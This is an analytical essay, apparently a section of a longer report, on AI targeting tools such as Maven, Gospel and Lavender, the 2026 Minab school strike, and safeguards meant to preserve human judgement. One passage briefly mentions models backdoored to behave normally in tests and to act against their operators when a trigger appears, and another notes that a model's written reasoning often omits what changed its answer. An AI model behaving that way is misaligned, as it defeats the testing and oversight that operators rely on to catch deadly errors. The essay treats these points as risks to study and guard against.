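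Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI's contribution was decisive because it closed the gap between what the government wanted and what the army's procedures could supply. He retells an account from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, in which the chief of staff told the cabinet, about 48 hours into the war, that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and was told the army did not have that many approved targets. By the 35th day, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

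Ben Daniel's essay is openly polemical, but the sequence of events fits his argument. The same anecdote also weakens it, because Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets", and told the army to bring down buildings. A government willing to bomb without approved targets might have destroyed much of Gaza even without Gospel. In that case, the software's main effect may have been to provide a file and a signature for each strike, which is also part of his case.

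### Delta in Ukraine

Much less is public about how Ukrainian officers use Delta to choose targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group Delta with Gospel and Lavender but stress that the systems differ substantially. A drone operator can often visually confirm a tank shown on Delta's map, but looking at a man rarely reveals whether he belongs to an armed group.

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews the reported uses of such software in Ukraine, Gaza and the American Maven project. It warns that without privileged access it is difficult to identify a system's precise role in any particular decision to use force. Descriptions of Delta's map therefore reveal little about how officers act on it.

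Ukraine received a basic version of Maven after the 2022 invasion, according to Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm. Snow, dense foliage and decoys made its detections less reliable, so a target's appearance on a shared map doesn't by itself show that the detection was correct.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The most quoted figure about Maven compares staff numbers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System to do the targeting work that had required 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then directed the agency in charge of Maven's image recognition, went further, saying that the smaller team had outperformed the larger one. The corps' first test of the system, in August 2020, had not gone especially well.

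The comparison is good evidence that the software saves labour, but much weaker evidence about the quality of decisions, because it includes no count of wrong targets in either year. Communications, sensors and weapons also changed over those 19 years, so Maven may not account for the whole reduction.

How much judgement the change removed depends on what the other 1,980 people did. If most of them copied coordinates between systems, the 20 who remain may have as much time for each decision as before. If many of them checked sources, the force has lost those checks. At one extreme, if the 20 had to examine as many targets as the 2,000 did, and as thoroughly, each person would have a hundred times as many.

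Figures for Maven's speed are hard to compare because officials count different things. Whitworth said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets", while Manson gave a figure of 5,000 targets processed in a day. If a cell of 20 people made 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, less than the single officer with 1,000 targets had in the earlier example.

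### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States used Maven throughout its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day, fewer than the 430 a day that Israel reported for the first five weeks in Gaza. Of the targets in Iran, about 2,000 were command posts and similar sites, 1,500 were air defences, 1,450 belonged to the country's industrial base, and some 8,000 were of other kinds.

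The White House said that all the targets were legitimate, but the New York Times and other news media documented destroyed civilian buildings. The count cannot settle that dispute because it doesn't include the evidence for each target. It also leaves out how many of the 13,000 the software proposed. Katrina Manson told Democracy Now! that AI was helping to identify and select targets and match them with weapons, but that the first thousand strikes were "not exclusively down to AI".

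Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote on 11 March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. His statement is authoritative about policy, but a human can make the final decision in 20 seconds, as the Israeli officer did. The statement doesn't cover how long an officer spends on a target, what the officer sees or how often anyone rejects a recommendation.

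### What the screen shows

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's display at a Palantir conference in March 2026. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications in one picture, where commanders used to consult eight or nine systems. When a user clicks on a target, the software proposes which unit should attack it, from what direction and with what weapon.

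According to Klare, the version that includes Anthropic's language model Claude can also list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says the language model scans and summarises relevant documents. Anthropic has since lost its Pentagon work in a dispute over permitted uses, and other companies are replacing it.

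None of these accounts mentions a display of the reasons for a recommendation, such as the weight the software gave each factor, though the classified system may have one. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* cites Gospel's reported lack of output explaining why it selected a target as a reason to doubt that any army would trust it with as much as the press accounts suggest.

More is publicly known about how Palantir's tools show nearby civilians. In 2025, company engineers demonstrated a "collateral concern check" to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The check searches a circle around the proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The user sets the radius and chooses the data, which always include the global no-strike list. Another tool, Target Workbench, can scan photographs, news reports and social media for signs of civilians, and the officer accepts or rejects each sign.

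This is close to the display of sources that an officer needs, though it covers the surroundings better than the target itself. Its weakness is that a search can find nothing even when protected sites are nearby. The magazine notes that no-strike lists can be out of date, so a nearby clinic may be missing from the list. A search radius of 100 metres will also miss a school 150 metres away.

### Individual strikes and missing records

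On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify them. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres from a parked car. The Pentagon accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

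When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. If the second answer is right, the first is weak evidence that AI wasn't used, because a force that doesn't record its use of AI would find no indication of it even if AI had been used.

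Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm. In them, the military investigates whether a strike harmed civilians, but so far it has not examined the technology that helped select the target. Even if these files were published in full, they might not show whether an officer had trusted software too much, because the military may never have recorded that information.

A book by Manson links Maven to one earlier attack. In October 2019 American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, relates that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The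 US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it. Better detection would not have prevented that mistake. Maven's detection made the attack possible, because the observers had not seen the vehicle.

### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

Shabibi also looked for an effect across many strikes, in an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published together on 18 November 2026. According to Manson, the American military introduced Maven's image recognition at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after. The figures in the table are from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for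 the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from a higher rate per strike.

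That higher rate could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four. Deaths per strike vary even more, because a single strike that hits a crowded house can change the average.

The increase in strikes is too large to be chance, but it has several possible causes besides Maven. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) says that reported strikes increased dramatically after the directive. The directive came about eight months before Maven arrived, so Shabibi's first period includes time under both the strict and loose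 rules, while the second has only loose ones. Strikes would probably have increased between the two periods even without Maven.

The military's count also shows a rise. US Africa Command carried out 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Nearly all of 2017 was before Maven. The rise was about a third, much smaller than the 2.4-fold rise between Shabibi's two periods. The command then carried out 28 strikes in the first months of 2019, so something besides the 2017 directive probably contributed. Its officials said that Somali forces had become more capable and were using information from raids to develop more targets. Better detection by Maven would have had a similar effect, and the two can't be distinguished from the strike totals.

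Shabibi acknowledges other causes, including approval of strikes at lower ranks and wider use of private contractors. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* also explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the researchers collecting reports changed in the middle of the second period. If the newer researchers found more of the local reports, recorded harm would rise even if actual harm did not.

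There are also reasons to take the concern about Maven seriously. One of Maven's purposes was to find more targets. Manson reports that in new terrain and uncertain conditions, the first models detected objects with an accuracy below 30 per cent, and at times below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

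The increase in civilian harm coincided with Maven's introduction, but the analysis's headline, that the introduction "saw increased civilian harm", is easily read as a claim about cause. The narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is better supported. If the software had made strikes much safer, the share that harmed civilians should have fallen, unless the looser rules cancelled out the gain. There are too few data to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

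Palantir, which took over much of Maven's work after Google left the project in 2018, responded that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The company gave no figures for Somalia, and the published analysis contains no response from the Pentagon. By early 2020 Africa Command had admitted only two civilian deaths in its Somali strikes, far fewer than Airwars' minimum. The looser standards may explain part of that gap. Experts told The Intercept that they could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

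A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, all after December 2017 and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could supply a list of the strikes that used Maven, and it rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

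## The strike on the school in Minab, Iran

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to AP (2026). Journalists have reconstructed in unusual detail how the building became a target, but most of what they know about the American side comes from anonymous officials.

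### Public statements and the UN inquiry

The US government has not directly accepted responsibility. President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without giving evidence, that the attack was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. On 24 June he said, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Admiral Cooper, whose command ran the campaign, testified in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base.

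The physical evidence suggests that the United States carried out the strike. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks.

In September a UN fact-finding mission of independent experts reported that two US cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base next door. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

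The mission's chair said in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that the experts had no access to Iran. They used satellite images, video and interviews with 73 witnesses for a report that also covers Iran's repression of protesters. This evidence can show what the building was and what hit it, but not what American officers saw on their screens.

The death toll is still uncertain. Airwars lists at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. These figures match the mission's exactly, so the two counts may not be independent. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, and the highest total given by Iranian officials is 175 or more. The number of missiles is also uncertain. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three impacts. The second hit a prayer room where the principal had reportedly moved the pupils after the first.

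The Americans aimed at the building, but they may not have known it was a school. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as finding that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". Accounts differ on which war crime the mission meant. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) identifies it as launching indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes quotes the mission as citing an attack directed at a civilian object.

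Just Security's earlier legal analysis found a breach of the duty to verify targets but probably no war crime, because international criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge. It added that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' mistake unless someone had specifically warned them about the wrong classification. Later reports say that commanders received warnings about old entries in general, but none says that anyone told them this building was a school.

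### How a former naval building stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The nearby watchtowers were gone, three public entrances had opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school had its own website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

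People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it sent its data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create coordinates for the strike. The agency had long given less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

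At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but no one updated the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late.

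The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up, and may already have shown a school. Semafor's sources say that officials missed subtle changes in satellite images. A more recent photograph would have helped only if someone had compared it with an older one.

Both databases carried warnings. Cohen writes for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his unnamed sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the software for developing targets.

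*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), an article from China's state news agency, is the fullest available summary of CNN's original report on the warnings. Pentagon leaders reportedly pressed officers for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Under this pressure, analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets because these were the greatest threat to American forces. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for the school site, were still out of date when the strikes started.

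Updating the mobile targets first made sense, since a launcher's old position is useless. The mistake was striking the remaining sites before anyone had rechecked them. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they created much of the time pressure themselves. Surprise may have justified attacking the naval base on the first day, before its crews could disperse. But Amnesty International found that guided weapons also hit 12 other structures in the compound, and the force could have struck those while it checked the building outside the fence.

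Vetting by intelligence agencies or a review by the military's civilian-harm specialists might also have caught the error. It is unclear whether Central Command asked the agencies to vet the target, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that the specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and it linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

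Within a week of the strike, Cohen reports, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. The DIA almost always carries out the third stage, a full review of the intelligence, but it had not begun by early July. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace this review. The investigating officer submitted findings to Central Command in April, but by 23 October the Pentagon had neither published them nor announced a release date. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections to release them.

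### Human error or misplaced trust in Maven

On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Officials had already told The New York Times that investigators had looked at AI models and other data software. They said that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common kind of human error.

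Semafor reached the same conclusion a week later, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. These sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists over many years. A fixed base like this would have come from such a list, while the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Semafor argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school.

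Bloomberg's September report, as EconoTimes summarises it, described a larger role for Maven. People involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and that Maven then recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

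These accounts are largely compatible. Both trace the error to records that people had failed to update, so Maven did not create the false label. But Semafor says Maven can select or rank existing targets, so it could still have recommended the site for the first day's strikes from an old list compiled by people.

Bloomberg's sources are in a better position to know what role Maven played. They took part in the review, while Semafor's sources mostly described how the military normally handles such targets. The New York Times also had sources close to the investigation, but they spoke in its first two weeks and stressed that the findings were preliminary. None of these sources spoke on the record, and people on either side may have had reasons to shift the blame. An officer who skipped a check might prefer to blame the software, and a supporter of Maven the database.

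The claim that staff trusted Maven too much is harder to establish. To show automation bias, investigators would need evidence that the same staff would have checked the site more carefully if a human analyst had proposed it. An earlier mistaken airstrike suggests they might not have. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and gave the military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. Planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. This happened before Maven existed, so officers can trust a target too much simply because it comes from an official source.

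Just Security suggests that Maven may have given the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence". That is possible, but no published account describes what Maven displayed for this site. The evidence that Maven increased the number of targets is stronger. Bloomberg's sources said it cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

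### Which explanations would have revealed the school

This strike provides only limited evidence about explanation methods because it is a single case and reports of it are incomplete. The error was a false entry in the data. Other methods might be more useful when a strike goes wrong because a model misclassified a photograph.

Suppose the software had used the weighted sum from the earlier example with targets P, Q and R. Nobody outside the military knows how Maven ranks targets, so the numbers here are invented. With a record that listed it as a naval building, the school might have scored 0.7 for military value, 0.4 for urgency, 0.9 for certainty of identification and 0.9 for low civilian risk. Under the third set of weights, which gives the most weight to sparing civilians, the school's total is 0.81, and it ranks first, just ahead of the fuel depot at 0.805.

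A feature attribution that compared the school with a target scoring zero on everything would break down the 0.81 like this:

| Criterion | Score from the false record | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Urgency | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Certainty of identification | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Low civilian risk | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

This explanation is faithful, because these numbers did produce the ranking. It would also have reassured the officer, since the largest contribution comes from the supposed absence of civilians. Giving civilian safety more weight makes things worse here, because the record falsely lists few civilians.

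A counterfactual explanation would have shown that the school would rank below launcher Q if its score for low civilian risk dropped below 0.525. That might have prompted someone to recheck the score. But the software could produce a similar statement for almost every site on a list of 1,000, so the statement about the school would not have given the officer a reason to check it first.

Showing similar past cases could have done harm. The closest matches would probably have been the other buildings in the compound, which did belong to the Revolutionary Guards. A confidence score based on the database entry would have been high for the same reason, and a second ranking system using that entry would have agreed with the first.

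A heat map would have been relevant only if an image model had classified the building, and no report says one did. Software that compares old and new satellite images would have been more useful. According to Semafor's sources, reviewers normally request such a comparison after noticing something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone requested one here. The comparison would have to run automatically to help with a building nobody suspects.

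A language model's explanation of the ranking would have depended on what the model had read. If it had read only the target folder, it would have repeated the military label. A model with internet access might have found the school's website, but by searching for new evidence, which doesn't require explaining a ranking. A readable formula would at least have shown whether the age of a record affected the score.

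A display of provenance is the most likely to have exposed the error. An officer who saw that the naval label dated from before 2016, and that nobody had confirmed it since, would have had a specific reason to ask for a current photograph. A link to the 2019 note would have been even better, because the note described a change at this site. To provide that link, someone would first have had to connect the analyst's tool to the target database.

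Even so, two details of the case are reasons not to rely on dates. Staff had reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. If the software had recorded each review as a check, the screen could have shown a recent date beside a false label. The databases also already carried a warning that information on Iranian targets needed updating, yet commanders reportedly went ahead. A general warning about many entries is easier to dismiss than an old date beside one building, but officers under orders to deliver targets quickly might have ignored the date too.

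A visible date is therefore useful only if someone has time to act on it. Checking 1,000 sites for an hour each would take 100 analysts ten hours. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency that supplies satellite imagery have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts working with the military's regional and other major commands. Many had other work, and some sites would need far more than an hour, but because the attack was planned, the military could have done a check of this size before the war or by delaying some strikes. An hour would probably have been more than enough for the school, which had a website and a painted sports field.

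## Rules, training and procedures meant to preserve human judgement

Most official rules on military AI require people to exercise judgement but don't specify what they must examine or for how long. Researchers have proposed more specific measures but have tested few of them on people making decisions.

### What the rules require

The main American policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems.

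On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" but does not require explanations. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the order places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The commanders who judge whether a review was careful enough may therefore be the ones who demanded more targets.

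The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules in June, as part of the defence bill for 2027. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. If the final law covers decision support as well as weapons, the record-keeping requirement would help with both. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

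Senator Mark Kelly, a sponsor of the bill's provisions on this subject, wants to write Directive 3000.09 into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that this would effectively override the president's order by keeping people in the "kill chain". That seems too strong, because the directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The House committee's bill would extend the directive to mission planning, which addresses the gap for decision support more directly. Congress was still working on the final bill in early December.

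International commitments are looser. NATO's 2021 strategy on AI made "explainability and traceability" one of six principles for responsible use, but the 2024 revision gives explainability less prominence and stresses faster adoption. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is non-binding. It calls for methods, data sources and documentation that defence personnel can audit, but not for an explanation of each output. An auditor could therefore confirm that a ranking formula works as designed while the officer on duty might still not know why a particular house ranks fourth.

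An officer could approve a target after 20 seconds and still comply with most of these rules. According to Oliverio, witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

### Eight measures and the evidence for them

The table grades eight practical measures by the strength of the evidence that they improve decisions. "Indirect" means that researchers have documented the failure a measure is meant to prevent but have not shown that the measure prevents it.

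| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where a system may be used | Conditions unlike those in training | Indirect |
| Tests before fielding | Unknown error rates | Indirect |
| Training in error rates | Misplaced trust or distrust | Mixed |
| Displayed dates and sources | Outdated records | Weak: mainly one strike |
| A second, independent check | Errors that one reviewer misses | Indirect |
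| A human judgement before the advice appears | Following wrong advice | Best: experiments with civilians |
| More review where civilians are at risk | Haste where a mistake would kill most | Indirect |
| Logs | Mistakes that nobody can investigate | Indirect |

### Before anyone uses the software

CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system. A standing order might let staff use the software to rank vehicles filmed in open country but not to nominate houses in a town. One approval for all conditions makes little sense because accuracy can vary widely between them. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Current versions may do much better, but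 a commander still needs to know how accurate the system is in specific conditions, such as fog, as well as on average.

Limits on the software's use add no work per target where it is allowed, but analysts have to do the work by hand where it is not. A commander who needs more targets can also relax the limits, much as the Israeli signals-intelligence unit reportedly widened Lavender's search criteria early in the war.

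Setting sensible limits requires test results. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's testing office to test systems in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The White House ordered officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days.

How much a test proves depends on the number of cases with known answers. A system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has about a one in 20 chance of getting 60 test cases all right, so 60 cases without a mistake are only just enough to suggest that the error rate is below 5 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 cases without a mistake. Testers can collect 300 photographs of known tanks quite easily, but they would find it much harder to find 300 people whose membership of an armed group is beyond doubt.

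Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an adversary could also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but acts against its operators' interests when a certain trigger appears. More test cases would not reveal this unless one happened to contain the trigger.

CSET treats the user and the machine as a single system, and a force could test them that way. In an exercise, instructors could plant 50 false targets in a list of 1,000 and count how many of them the staff approve. This would take 20 reviewers a full day, but it would measure whether people catch the software's mistakes, which a test of the software alone does not.

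Training takes days per person but adds no time per target. CSET proposes examinations for people who use these systems in lethal operations, and regular recertification of their units. Experimental support for training is mixed. People selecting job candidates checked more thoroughly after a warning about errors, but greater knowledge of AI did not significantly help the cadets at West Point. This suggests teaching officers when their own system fails, for instance in poor visibility, as well as how AI works in general.

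Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that officers who repeatedly defer to software may lose the ability to assess targets themselves, so courses should include practice without the software. No course teaches an officer to recognise a false database entry that looks like a true one.

### On the officer's screen

A date and source beside each item might have revealed that the entry for the school in Minab was old. Reading a date takes seconds, but following it up takes much longer. In the earlier example, 20 reviewers have 480 working hours between them in a day to review 1,000 targets. If a tenth of the targets have old records and each needs an hour of checking, the follow-up takes 100 hours, or about a fifth of the total.

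Officers in a hurry can skip checking a recent photograph of a building unless a rule prevents it. A force could keep any building off the strike list until someone has looked at a photograph taken within, say, the past month. The software would then have to record when the photograph was taken, not when someone last reviewed the entry.

A second reviewer helps most when they use a different source and do not know what the first reviewer decided. Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets are wrong and the first reviewer catches 40 per cent of the errors, which leaves 30. A second reviewer who is equally good and fully independent would reduce that to 18. If the second reviewer instead accepts the first one's approvals half the time without checking them, 24 errors remain.

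With the same number of staff, requiring two reviews per target cuts the time for each from about 29 minutes to about 14. Two reviewers still catch more errors together than one with twice the time, provided each catches more than about 23 per cent. This advantage disappears if both use the same outdated record.

The procedure with the best experimental support is to have officers record their own judgement before they see the system's advice. In laboratory experiments with puzzles, this made hurried people less likely to follow flawed advice, though they took longer over each puzzle. In a command post, an analyst might look at a photograph and write "warehouse, two lorries, no guards" before the screen shows "weapons store, rank 4". The analyst would then have a specific discrepancy to check.

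This is harder when software nominates the targets, because analysts know the software has already selected every building they see. A headquarters could mix in other buildings, perhaps one for every ten nominations, and show them all in the same format. That would add 10 per cent to the work, but it would keep analysts from assuming that everything on the screen is a target. It would also show how often they approve a building that nobody had any reason to suspect.

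### Logs for later inquiry

A useful log records what data the software had, what it recommended, how long the officer had the file open and what the officer decided. The computer can store this automatically, so logging takes almost no staff time. Such a log could have shown how common the 20-second reviews in Israel were, and whether Maven contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

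CSET proposes giving each unit a responsible-AI officer who would report failures and user mistakes to a higher authority, as safety officers already do with accidents. This would also address the risk that nobody reads the logs.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the logs to include the model's written reasoning so that its outputs can be explained and audited. Investigators should have that text, but Young's tests with planted hints showed that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what changed its answer. Investigators will learn more by rerunning the model on the stored data and changing one item at a time, which requires the force to keep a copy of the exact model version it used.

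Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each attack in which AI helped generate the target. This would make it easier to establish responsibility afterwards. It may do less to improve the decision, since in the experiment on job candidates, stressing people's responsibility had no significant effect on how carefully they checked recommendations.

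### Central Command's changes after Minab

Central Command has changed its software and procedures since the strike on the school. According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (22 September 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

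The automatic flags address a weakness in the old procedure. According to Semafor, reviewers normally checked each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but they requested a computer comparison of satellite images only if something seemed odd. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps, which would add evidence from outside the military database.

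Suppose, as an invented example, that a database of 1,000 sites wrongly labels five as military, and that the checking software flags 80 per cent of the wrong labels and 10 per cent of the correct ones. It would flag about 104 sites, four of them wrongly labelled. At an hour per site, analysts could check these in about 104 hours, compared with 1,000 for the whole list. The fifth wrong label would remain among the nearly 900 unflagged sites, and the lack of a flag might lead reviewers to check those less carefully than before.

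Maven cannot correct the military's official databases. An analyst may see a flag and cancel a strike, but unless someone also corrects the database entry, the same false label can appear on the next target list. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not add or remove targets by itself, so a flag has no effect unless a person acts on it. Before the war, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their data were out of date. The article doesn't say whether a flag now blocks a strike until someone has resolved it.

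Using AI to verify intelligence is reasonable if the software brings in new evidence, but software that only rereads the same files will tend to repeat their errors. Public sources are also risky, because an enemy could create a website for a school that does not exist. The article gives no figures on how many false entries the new checks have found or missed. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that outdated intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes.

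### The military case for speed

Most of these measures take time, and delay can also get people killed. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the US Army War College by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, makes this argument. In the counterinsurgency wars of the past two decades, staff could spend weeks or months on one target. In a war against a large modern army, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff expect thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles that threaten friendly troops. Staff normally plan attacks 24 to 96 hours ahead, and many of those vehicles will have moved by then. While a target waits for an analyst, the enemy can keep firing. The White House also says that rivals are using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

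Whether a check is worth the delay depends on the target. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always reveals a mistake. If a launcher has a 30 per cent chance of firing in that time, and would kill ten soldiers if it did, waiting loses three lives on average. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the launcher is really a lorry with two civilians inside, the check saves only 0.1 lives on average. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a supposed barracks is a school with 100 pupils inside. The same check saves five lives on average, and delaying an attack on a building by ten minutes usually does very little harm. Officers won't know these numbers precisely, but the two cases differ so much that rough estimates are enough.

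Lowrance and colleagues also propose varying the amount of checking from target to target. Their controller would use fuzzy logic, which applies rules to judgements of degree such as "fairly confident", to determine which steps a person must verify and which the software can complete alone. It would take into account the AI's confidence, the commander's tolerance for risk and the likely harm to civilians and friendly troops. A person would always make the final decision to attack.

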